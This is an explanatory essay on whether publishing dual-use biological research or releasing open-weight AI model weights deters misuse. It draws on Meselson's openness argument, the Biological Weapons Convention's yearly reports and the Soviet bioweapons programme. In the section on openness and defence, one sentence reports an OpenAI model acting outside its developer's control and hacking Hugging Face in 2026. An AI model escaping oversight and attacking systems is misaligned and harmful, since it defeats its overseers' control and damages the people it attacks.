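# Whether publishing dual-use research deters misuse, and whether releasing AI model weights does

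## What is disclosed, who might misuse it, and what deterrence means

Some research and software is as useful to people who want to do harm as to the people who made it. Debates over whether to release it usually weigh the benefits of openness, above all faster science, against the risk of misuse. Some scientists and arms controllers go further, claiming that publishing biomedical research of military relevance and reporting it to other governments makes misuse less likely. Supporters of releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download have argued similarly. Both claims depend on what people release and who is thinking of misusing it.

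### A vaccine trial and a weights file

*Phase 1 clinical trial of Hantaan and Puumala virus DNA vaccines*, published in November 2024, is a fairly ordinary military medicine paper. Hantaan and Puumala are hantaviruses, which people catch from rodents. A phase 1 trial is an early, small test in people, mainly of safety. The researchers recruited healthy volunteers aged 18 to 49 through the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in Maryland. They gave the vaccines with a needle-free device that drives half a millilitre of liquid through the skin at high pressure.

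On the day the article came out, readers could check the methods, borrow the design for their own trial, or note that the US Army was working on protection against these two viruses, but they could not vaccinate anyone. Other scientists benefited from such papers later, and only with further work. *Vaccines Against Hantavirus Infections*, a review from October 2026, covers ten trials, with 919 people in the safety data and one serious adverse event. One of the trials tested a vaccine against a related virus, Andes. A month after the booster, 5 of 9 volunteers tested positive for antibodies in one group that had received a placebo in place of a priming injection, compared with 8 or 9 of 9 in each of the other three groups. The reviewers concluded that the schedule mattered more than the dose, though groups of nine provide only weak evidence. When Andes virus broke out in 2026, the leading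 vaccine candidate came from the US Army's infectious disease institute, according to *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections*. It had only protected hamsters and completed one phase 1 study.

The second case is the release of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. On 15 October 2026 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks. It has 816 billion of them, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Anyone could download them that day from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Running the model takes about a terabyte of memory, and four suitable Apple desktop computers cost roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*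 (2026). People without that money could use the model through one of several hosting companies, which Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) lists. So on the day of release a stranger could use the model and, with enough skill and computing power, alter it. Mint reports that the model received extra safety training because people can modify an open-weight model and run it on their own. Such training, along with filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, is called safeguards.

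An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. Open-weight models are not necessarily fully open. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that their developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves, so outsiders get the finished model without the process that produced it. The vaccine article is closer to the reverse, because it teaches readers how a team did something, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can use its capabilities immediately.

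### Dual use and the skill to misuse it

Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), American policy once used the term more narrowly, for work with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics was the standard example, and the Cold War worry was that Western technology would reach the Soviet Union. Attention moved to biology and terrorism after the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in the 1990s and someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the press in October 2001.

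The broad definition covers almost everything biologists do, so a US advisory board set up in 2005 defined a narrower category, "dual use research of concern." This is work that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. A vaccine trial in healthy adults doesn't easily fit this category, but it is still dual-use in the broad sense, because learning what an army can protect its soldiers against also reveals something about what it can't.

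In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues prefer the term "information hazards" for risks that arise from spreading true information, and they argue that the size of the hazard depends on who receives it. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Between those extremes, some would-be misusers lack money, time or equipment, and others lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that no published text captures. A finding that is useless to a lone terrorist can therefore be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government.

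### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter people is to persuade them that an action is not worth taking. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment raises what Snyder called "the aggressor's estimate of possible costs" by making the attacker expect retaliation, without changing the attack's chance of success.

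Both fit into one comparison. Schaub (2009) describes the adversary as setting the expected value of going ahead against the expected value of holding back. Written out, an actor goes ahead when

p × B − C − q × S > V

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success, C the cost of mounting the attack, q the chance of punishment, S its severity, and V the value of leaving things as they are. Every quantity is the attacker's own estimate. Denial lowers p, or sometimes B. Punishment raises q or S.

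Suppose an attack is worth 100 to the attacker and costs 10 to mount, with an even chance of success, no fear of punishment, and V at zero. The left side is 40, so the attacker goes ahead. If the other side prepares and the chance of success falls to one in twenty, the left side drops to −5, and the attacker gives up. But an attacker who values success at 1,000 still gets 40 at those odds. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva make the general point in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that even a small chance of success and a high chance of punishment will not deter an attacker who is motivated enough.

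Punishment requires more than denial does. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, the deterrer must be able to threaten something that the adversary values above the expected gain from acting, and the adversary must believe both that the threat is real and that the deterrer will hold back if the adversary does. Someone must also identify the attacker, which specialists call attribution. Denial avoids many of these requirements. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) notes that a government can show its defences in exercises more easily than it can prove its will to retaliate, and that the defences remain useful if the attack comes anyway.

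Trager and Zagorcheva's definition of deterrence also requires that the deterrer impose the costs, at least in some circumstances. An author who publishes a finding imposes no cost on anybody. If publication deters, it is because somebody else acts on the finding, for example by stocking a vaccine or threatening sanctions, and the would-be attacker expects them to.

### What has to hold for a disclosure to deter

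The claim that a particular release deterred misuse, or will deter it, needs four things to be true together:

1. Some actor was considering misuse.
2. Its plan depended on something that the disclosure changes.
3. The actor learns of the change.
4. It then expects too little gain to go on.

The first condition is the hardest to check, because an attack that never happens looks the same whether somebody abandoned it or nobody planned it. A decade without attacks after a publication is weak evidence of deterrence unless there is also some record of what the potential attacker was thinking. It is easier to judge whether the disclosure would affect the attacker's plan. An article about a hantavirus vaccine wouldn't deter someone planning to use a different agent, and a downloadable AI model wouldn't deter a criminal who was never counting on having better software than the victim.

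Deterrence requires the target to learn of the change, and governments often get this part wrong. Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), argued that a policy has its intended effect only if the target sees it as its makers intended, and that leaders rarely check. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials instead decided that Washington needed the warning. Lewis and colleagues give two examples in which public information about biological weapons encouraged those who received it to develop them. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took it as a sign that those powers thought them useful, and started its own programme. Much later, American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin one.

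In the last condition, "too little gain" means too little compared with the alternatives, which include other attacks. If an actor switches to another attack, whether the disclosure did any good depends on how much worse that attack is for the actor.

None of this affects the other reasons for openness, which are often better. Many scientists credit openness with much of the growth of knowledge, as the National Academies note, and businesses like open-weight models because they can cost less than closed ones. Openness also helps people defend themselves, which Snyder distinguished from deterrence because defence reduces the damage once deterrence has failed. After an OpenAI model acting outside its developer's control hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's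 *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Access to open weights helped Hugging Face but did not prevent the attack, and the incident is not evidence that such access would deter future attackers.

### Three kinds of actor

Some governments with laboratories and trained staff want a secret advantage over their rivals, one they have only because others lack their knowledge or abilities. Publication tells such a government little that it could not find out for itself. Lewis and colleagues make this point about sophisticated adversaries in general, arguing that such adversaries probably already have information that is easy to discover, or soon will. But publication can also inform the government's rivals, which shrinks its advantage.

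Other governments fear being caught. A government that secretly breaks a treaty it has signed can be punished, because it can be located and has trading partners and a reputation to lose. The same government often also hopes to gain an edge, and a disclosure that weakens that hope may not affect its fear of being caught.

Small groups that want to do harm, by contrast, have no secret to lose, since their plans rarely depend on knowing something nobody else knows. They have also made no promise to other states that inspectors could catch them breaking. Lewis and colleagues warn that where many unskilled people might do harm, publishing even an easily rediscovered insight can be risky, because many of them would not have found it themselves. As Trager and Zagorcheva summarise it, the standard argument that terrorists cannot be deterred is that they are irrational, willing to die, or lack a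 "return address" for retaliation.

Trager and Zagorcheva reject that case. They argue that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies to suit them. A group's supporters are often less committed than its fighters, and governments can threaten its political aims even when they cannot find its members. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments met some of its political demands and could withdraw what they had given if the group worked with al-Qaeda. The argument is persuasive, but the means of pressure it describes belong to governments with something to grant or take away. Publishing an article or model weights provides no such pressure. If openness deters small groups, it has to do so by denial, that is, by making their attacks likely to fail.

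### Four ways openness could deter

Only the first of the mechanisms below works through punishment; the rest are forms of denial.

- Openness could expose cheating, because a government that hides a weapons programme would have to expect others to notice what is missing from its published work, or from the yearly reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, have agreed to exchange.
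- It could spoil surprise, because a weapon that the other side already knows about, and has had time to prepare for, is worth less to whoever meant to use it.
- It could help build defences, because more people working from the same findings may produce vaccines, detectors or software repairs sooner, and an attack against a prepared target is likelier to fail.
- It could give everyone the same means, because an attacker whose tools are also in the hands of every potential victim has no unique advantage over them.

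## Openness and treaty reports as evidence that a state has no weapons programme

The idea that openness could expose cheating goes back to an American decision about secrecy. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and a few months later he gave up toxin weapons too. The military kept its laboratories, so officials had to decide what work to do there and who could see it.

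In March 1970 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970), a group of scientists who advised the White House, sought opinions from outside experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The panel asked, among other things, whether the United States could run its whole defensive programme in the open and still protect national security.

### What secrecy costs an honest government

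Meselson's memo of 10 July 1970 began with the main argument for secrecy, which was that defenders cannot prepare for a weapon they know nothing about, so they should secretly develop new agents to see what an enemy might create. For example, if an enemy could create a germ that gas masks would not stop, the army would need to know so that it could order protective suits. Meselson answered that the army could order the suits anyway, because general-purpose protection does not depend on the exact properties of each germ. The army was already improving such equipment. He knew of no example that made a better case for secrecy, though he wanted independent scientists to review the question from time to time.

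He thought developing new agents would do harm, even for purely defensive purposes. The agents might escape, and the research would keep advancing germ warfare technology, which people who had not really renounced such weapons might obtain. The work would also make Nixon's promise hard to believe. If others thought secret biological laboratories existed, he wrote, it would be "impossible to dispel the suspicion that biological weapons were being developed."

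From the outside, a secret vaccine laboratory looks much like a secret weapons laboratory. An honest government that keeps its work secret therefore cannot show that it is honest, and its rivals may start weapons programmes of their own in case it isn't. But the memo showed only that secrecy harms an honest government, not that a government with open laboratories must be honest.

### From open laboratories to compliance

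Meselson made that further argument in June 1991, in the newsletter of UNIDIR (1991), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were about to meet in Geneva to review the treaty, and he was proposing ways to strengthen it. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The BWC bans developing, producing, possessing and transferring biological weapons.
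2. A member that did any of this openly would be admitting that it had broken the treaty, so a member that does it has to hide it.
3. A member that can show that its biological work is open has therefore shown that it is keeping the treaty.

If weapons work always involves secrecy, then a country with no secrecy has no weapons work. This inference is valid, but the absence of secrecy is hard to establish, because an outsider has to know that the country is hiding nothing anywhere. A tour of one laboratory shows only that nothing is hidden there.

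Meselson claimed that openness, together with regular declarations about a country's biodefence programme, would reassure other governments that might otherwise become suspicious. It would also give them a baseline, so that if something changed they would know what to ask about and where to look, and it would discourage cheating.

Strictly speaking, only discouraging cheating is deterrence, but reassurance can also prevent weapons programmes. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* argues that governments can misread each other's biological research and start an arms race out of fear, and that transparency makes this less likely.

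Meselson discussed two accusations that had gone unresolved for years. One concerned a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet government attributed to bad meat and the US government to an accident at an illegal weapons plant. The other was the American charge that the Soviet Union had been involved in spreading toxins, known as "yellow rain," over Southeast Asia. Every sample of the yellow material that scientists had properly examined under a microscope contained a lot of pollen, and none had proved to be anything other than bee droppings. Openness at Soviet laboratories could have helped resolve the first dispute, but it would have done little to resolve the second, because the United States needed to re-examine its own evidence.

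### The "any part of a declared facility" test

To treat openness as evidence, governments need a definition of it that they can check. Meselson proposed that, at a minimum, visitors must be able to enter any part of a declared facility and get answers to questions about its safety precautions and the general nature of its work. He suggested that a foreign exchange scientist or safety officer might provide more assurance than a formal inspection. He didn't explain why, but somebody who works in a building for months is probably harder to fool than a team that visits for a day.

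He allowed a few exceptions. A government could withhold its detailed plans for protecting people against an attack and details of how it checks other countries' compliance. Companies could protect their commercial secrets as they already did during product and workplace inspections. These exceptions are reasonable, but they give a dishonest government a respectable reason to keep some things from visitors.

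Meselson also wanted every member to file a yearly declaration giving the exact location of each relevant laboratory, its sources of funding, its main projects and the titles of all the articles its staff had published in the past year. Members would give "favourable consideration" to requests for visits, but would not have to agree to them. These proposals covered declared sites. The hardest part of the problem was undeclared sites, where a cheat would most likely do the banned work. Meselson suggested that members return to that question once the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was still under negotiation, had come into force.

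### The yearly reports

BWC members already had a basic reporting system, the confidence-building measures (CBMs). In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions." Experts from 39 countries worked out the details in 1987, and members expanded the system considerably at their 1991 conference. In 2011 they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists and was the part of the system most like Meselson's exchange visits.

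Six measures remain, as UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* lists them. UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.

| Form | What a government reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes, their funding and their facilities |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations that implement the treaty |
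| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 |
| G | Vaccine factories |

Form C comes closest to the claim that publication builds trust. In the agreed wording, reproduced in UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), members encourage the publication of research directly related to the treaty in journals that other members can generally obtain. They recommend that basic research in the biosciences "should generally be unclassified," and that applied research should be too, as far as possible, without infringing on "national and commercial interests." This is only a recommendation, and each government decides what its national interests are. Under the guide, officials needn't list every relevant article. The sample form, based on one from Denmark, names two publications and states the government's support for publication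 that follows good biosecurity practice.

Part 2 of Form A produces more useful information, because a government that declares a biodefence programme must describe each main facility, including its publication policy and the papers from the past twelve months. The guide's example is the German army's microbiology institute in Munich, which in 2011 had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and a budget of about €5 million. It had 1,258 square metres of laboratory at the second of the four containment levels and 67 at the third. The institute's policy was to publish results in scientific journals as well as report them to the defence ministry, and the form lists papers by its staff.

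Meselson had this kind of baseline in mind. If the institute had tripled its high-containment space the next year and published half as many papers, another government would have had good reason to ask why.

Governments sometimes report embarrassing events. The guide's example of Form B, based on a British report, lists an escape from a laboratory as the suspected source of a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey. But the British public already knew about that outbreak, and the form links to a government web page about it, so the example isn't evidence that a government would report something nobody else had noticed.

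### Who reports, and who can read the reports

Every member should report by 15 April each year, even if it has nothing to declare, but for more than thirty years most did not. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that serves the treaty, counts the reports for each year up to 2021 in *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The 2023 figure comes from *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and Vahey, 2024).

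| Years | Reports in each year, in order |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2023 | 104 |

The first year in which half of the members reported was 2021, and the number reporting first passed 100 in 2023. Of the 183 members in the unit's tables, 65 reported in every year from 2017 to 2021 and 82 did not report at all in those years. The Bahamas, Tonga and Zambia are among the members that have never reported, and it would be odd to treat their failure to report as a sign of a weapons programme. When so many members do not report, a missing report hardly stands out, which weakens the idea that cheats would give themselves away by what they leave out.

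All members can read all the reports on a shared website. Everyone else can read only those that the reporting government has made public. These made up 35 to 40 per cent of reports between 2017 and 2021, and 31 of the 104 in 2023. Governments can submit reports in any of the UN's six official languages. About two-thirds are in English, and the treaty has no budget for translation. One expert told Shearer and her colleagues that manual translation might cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget.

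### What the experts think of the reports

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from national delegations and 15 independent experts about the CBMs. Many were worried about inaccurate or missing information. Several argued that governments share only what they want to because no law compels them to report, and interviewees doubted that any government would volunteer something incriminating. Some errors are unintentional, since governments disagree about what counts as biodefence and a small ministry may not know about every laboratory in its country.

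Hardly anyone analyses the reports. The Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to study their content and publishes only participation statistics. Governments have to analyse the reports themselves, and even wealthy ones may not find the time. No formal process exists for checking a report or asking about a discrepancy. A few delegations said they had raised questions directly with another government.

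The interviewees also thought that parts of the system were out of date. Outside biodefence programmes, Form A mainly covers laboratories with the highest containment, although much high-risk research can take place in laboratories with lower containment. Several said that papers now appear in public databases sooner than in a yearly report. They saw more value in descriptions of research programmes than in lists of articles.

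These are opinions, and the team did not audit the reports or judge whether the interviewees were right. But many of the critics work inside the system and would have reason to defend it. They also saw benefits, such as learning more about their own country's laboratories while filling in the forms.

### A cheat can open its declared laboratories too

A government with a secret weapons programme can publish its legitimate research, file its reports on time and welcome visitors to the sites it has declared. The Soviet Union filed reports every year from 1987, while it was still running such a programme.

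An open laboratory should reassure a suspicious neighbour less if a country hiding a weapons programme could easily open one too. In an invented example, the neighbour thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a hidden programme, and that 90 per cent of honest countries would file full reports and admit visitors. If 60 per cent of cheats could do the same, the reports and visits should lower the neighbour's estimate only to about 14 per cent. If only 5 per cent of cheats could, the estimate should fall to a little over 1 per cent. Written reports are probably closer to the first case, because a cheat can fill in a form as easily as anyone else, while long stays by foreign scientists are closer to the second.

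Defenders of openness can reply that hiding a programme takes people, buildings and money, and that the more a government declares, the more chances others have to find inconsistencies in its account. In a February 1991 report to Congress, which Meselson quotes, the American government welcomed the Soviet declarations but noted that they left out some of the facilities where it believed illegal work was going on.

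So the declared baseline was useful only to a government that had its own intelligence to compare it with. The reply has also weakened over time. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees said that, with modern biotechnology, work that once required large-scale production can be done on a much smaller scale, so that staff numbers and floor space reveal less than they used to.

*Doubts about confidence* argues that confidence-building generally works only for countries that other governments neither trust nor deeply distrust. Governments don't need reports from a country they already trust, and they won't believe reports from one they deeply distrust.

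### Reports deter only if somebody checks them

To deter cheating, a report has to raise the cheat's own estimate of the chance of punishment, which is q in the comparison of gains and costs that Schaub describes. Suppose a government values a successful weapons programme at 100, expects the programme to cost 10 and gives it an even chance of success. If punishment, perhaps sanctions and lost allies, would mean a loss of 400, the government will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of punishment is at least one in ten. A report that nobody reads does little to raise its estimate to that level.

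One reply is that governments can check the reports without a referee. They can study those of the few countries that worry them, and under Article V of the treaty they can call for consultations. A false report also gives accusers something specific to point to, which they would lack if the state had reported nothing. These advantages depend on a government that is both suspicious and well informed, and an accusation does not always lead to punishment. The Sverdlovsk dispute had gone on for more than a decade when Meselson wrote.

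Another reply is to supplement the reports. UNIDIR (2023) suggests visits, peer review, joint research and the use of public data on publications, patents and trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out options in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025) for collecting and analysing data, and for the procedures and institutions this would require. Most of these ideas would bring the system closer to verification, a formal way of checking whether members comply, which members have argued about for decades.

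### The working group

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the United States withdrew its support partly because it thought the protocol would falsely suggest that an international body could verify whether a country had a weapons programme. Checks that reassure people without catching cheats could leave honest governments worse prepared.

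In 2022 the members set up a new working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include transparency and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and met again in February and August 2026.

Early in the August session, delegations objected in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted "to be serious." By the next morning the group had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of the draft text. That agreement is provisional, so no member has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails.

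Some of the points still in dispute are among the most important for Meselson's argument. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Russia wanted the group to commit to considering existing proposals for changing the CBMs, including its own proposal that countries report their military laboratories abroad. Several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought this proposal was politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation with poorer countries. Governments can also use transparency rules to embarrass each other, so more disclosure does not necessarily reduce suspicion.

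David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix wrote in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (1 September 2026) that it was unclear whether the convention's working group had made enough progress to finish on time. At the start of December the group had one session left, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists for 7 to 11 December. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Its chair has warned that if that conference only starts a new process, members may have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to put any changes into effect.

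### Openness proves compliance only where there is a ban

Even with stronger checks, compliance with the BWC would be difficult to judge. The treaty allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes, so the same experiment may be legal or illegal depending on why it is done. Bas ter Haar, another contributor to the 1991 newsletter, discussed how hard it is to verify intentions.

Meselson's approach partly avoids the problem, because visitors don't have to work out the purpose of each experiment if a government with illegal purposes would never let them in. But this works only if the illegal work would look suspicious to a visitor. A government that could pass off weapons research as defence might let visitors see it.

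The argument that openness is evidence of innocence also depends on the treaty's ban, which gives a guilty member something to hide. A country that has not joined the BWC has made no promise under it not to develop biological weapons, and could in principle do so openly. Its openness would tell its neighbours what it was doing, which might help them prepare, but could not show that it was keeping a treaty commitment. The same is true of a company that publishes reports on its AI models where no rule forbids the conduct that worries outsiders.

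## The United States' unclassified biodefence programme and the Soviet response

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and for about twenty years the United States ran an unclassified biodefence laboratory. This is the closest historical test of whether open research discourages a hostile government. During the Second World War, American scientists had already begun arguing about how much to publish.

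### Publishing the wartime results

During the Second World War the United States studied biological weapons in secret at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Early in 1945 scientists there asked an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences what they could publish, according to Stacy Okutani's doctoral thesis *Structuring Biodefense* (2007). Even a harmless paper would show that its author worked at Detrick and hint at the camp's purpose. Late that year the military decided to keep weapons work secret and release findings of general scientific value. It also allowed most papers on defence if they did not mention biological warfare. Within six months journals had accepted nearly 100 papers.

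Outsiders still knew little about the programme. In June 1946 *The New Republic* complained that the government had published an official account of the atomic bomb project but nothing comparable on germ warfare. The general in charge wanted an authoritative reply. One adviser worried that a report limited to known facts would claim so little that Congress might cut the budget. Detrick's scientific director suggested using a review that the scientists Theodor Rosebury and Elvin Kabat had written in 1942 from public sources.

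The review appeared in the *Journal of Immunology* in May 1947. Its 90 pages covered which germs an army might use, how it might use them and how to protect against them. The journal's editor hoped it would inform debate about the moral and political issues. He also remarked that many developments the authors had discussed as possibilities had since become realities, "as evidenced by recent publications." A careful reader could therefore compare the old review with the new papers and work out some of what the secret programme had achieved. Later in 1947 the Army banned publications on biological weapons, but in 1949 Rosebury published *Peace or Pestilence*, a book for the public about how to avoid biological warfare.

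Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reports that some of these scientists called Rosebury's article and book the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Slides on the 2012 book from the University of Maryland (2013) rank Rosebury's writings as a much more important source than the Japanese records and scientists that the Red Army captured in 1945. Elsewhere in his 2016 paper, however, Zilinskas gives the Japanese material most of the credit.

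These accounts come from people recalling decisions that were made decades earlier and in which they took no part. But they all suggest that at least some Soviet officials concluded from Rosebury's work that biological weapons were worth having, although he wrote it to warn people against them.

### What USAMRIID published and what it gave up

By 1969 the American programme had produced usable weapons but little protection against them. Its vaccines were experimental, and the small supplies were meant only for the military. A government review that November found that no system for detecting an attack was in use or in prospect, and that there was no useful intelligence on Soviet production or stockpiles.

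Okutani points out that the secret weapons were also a poor deterrent. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy knows about it, but an enemy who knew which germs the Americans had could stock vaccines and drugs against them.

After President Nixon ended the offensive programme, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) continued the defensive work at Detrick. From 1969 to 1990 all of its research was unclassified, although the Army could still classify particular results that affected national security, and intelligence agencies kept their analyses of foreign threats secret. The Army restated this policy in 1989, even though it had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating.

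Okutani went through the institute's annual reports for the period, two of which are missing, and added up its spending and publications.

| Area | Spending | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and treatments | $119.5 million | 943 |
| How the diseases work | $56.1 million | 559 |
| Detection | $16.8 million | 260 |
| Total | $192.4 million | 1,762 |

That is a little more than one publication per scientist per year, on an average budget of about $23 million a year in 2006 dollars.

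The institute also gave up several kinds of threat study. Before 1969 the military had run tests in public places, including subways, to see how vulnerable Americans were to a covert attack. Okutani found no reports of such tests afterwards. USAMRIID did not investigate new ways of delivering germs or create new pathogens, and the Army prohibited the development of more virulent strains. When the institute's scientists exposed animals to airborne germs, they were usually testing whether a vaccine or drug worked. Okutani concedes that some of the basic research, which included work on antibiotic resistance, could look offensive out of context.

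A sceptic could say that the institute managed without threat studies only because the old weapons programme had already done them. Okutani replies that USAMRIID also worked on Hantaan, Ebola and Marburg viruses, which the weapons programme had not studied, and that scientists can test a vaccine in animals without first building a weapon. This is a good answer for vaccines and drugs, but a weaker one for weapons that nobody at the institute had thought of.

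The research produced many experimental vaccines and treatments, but the US drug regulator approved only two products, an anthrax vaccine and the antiviral drug ribavirin, which was approved for a common respiratory virus. According to Okutani, ribavirin also cut deaths from Lassa fever from 73 to 8 per cent when given early.

Openness helped with some of this work. American and Argentine scientists developed a vaccine against Argentine haemorrhagic fever together, and USAMRIID ran a trial of ribavirin in China, where Hantaan infections occur every year. In 1986, the institute hosted research fellows from nine countries, including China. Okutani finds it hard to imagine China letting Americans test drugs on its citizens if a secret military programme had developed them.

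She judges the programme largely a success, but nobody made sure that enough vaccine was in stock, which matters a good deal for deterrence. The tularemia vaccine made in the 1960s had run out by the 1980s, and stocks of several others also ran down. A Soviet planner could have read hundreds of American papers without finding any sign that American civilians had vaccines.

USAMRIID was also less open than its policy suggests. Very little of its anthrax work reached the general scientific literature, least of all some disappointing tests of the existing vaccine. Not publishing those tests was probably sensible, since their results would have been among the most useful to an attacker.

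### The Soviet decision

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union signed the BWC the following April. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian front. The University of Maryland slides say that about 15 per cent of the work at its institutes was civilian, to provide cover. One institute had 4,200 staff, of whom 30 were cleared to know that the purpose was offensive.

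The new Soviet programme used genetic engineering, and one of its aims was to defeat an enemy's vaccines, antibiotics and detection methods. Good defences therefore gave its scientists something to design around, but none of the evidence shows that they used USAMRIID's papers to do it.

American openness was at most a small reason for the expansion. Zilinskas gives the largest role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs but would give full support to one weapon. The Soviet armed forces believed that the United States was ahead, and they had fought China on the border in 1969.

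### What Soviet officials made of American openness

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister and three other officials visited the former American weapons laboratories, which were about to become a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, and the minister later complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the University of Maryland slides, the KGB never showed them any evidence. Officials claimed that the American laboratories had closed because the work had moved to universities and private companies.

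Published articles could make the suspicion worse. In 1970 an American military journal ran an article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas argues that in the Soviet Union an article like that would almost always have meant the government approved of the idea, and that Soviet officers probably read the American one the same way. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited public Pentagon budget documents to accuse the United States of long-running research on "genetic weapons." Zilinskas is certain that such articles reached the general who ran the Soviet programme, but he infers this without a document to prove it.

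Not everyone can have believed the KGB's story. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended. They may have seen the news as an opportunity, and the University of Maryland slides list the chance of a one-sided advantage among the possible Soviet motives. This is a problem for the idea that openness reassures, because officials who disbelieved the Americans felt threatened, while those who believed them could see that a Soviet programme would have no American rival.

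Soviet engineers also learned from American documents. In the 1970s the United States declassified many records of its old weapons programme, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembles a design in them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the 2012 book. The US government moved to reclassify many of the records in 2001, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for decades. These were weapons records, not vaccine research, and they did more obvious harm than anything in USAMRIID's 1,762 publications.

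### The American deception

Soviet officials had another reason to doubt Nixon's announcement, because American agencies were secretly contradicting it. From about 1965 the United States had been feeding Moscow false information about its biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. After November 1969 the false information included a claim that the United States was keeping a secret offensive programme. According to the University of Maryland slides, the operation went on until mid-1971, when the FBI briefed a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the White House. It is unclear whether anybody ever tried to correct the story in Moscow.

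In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the American operation "a horrendous mistake." They think it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

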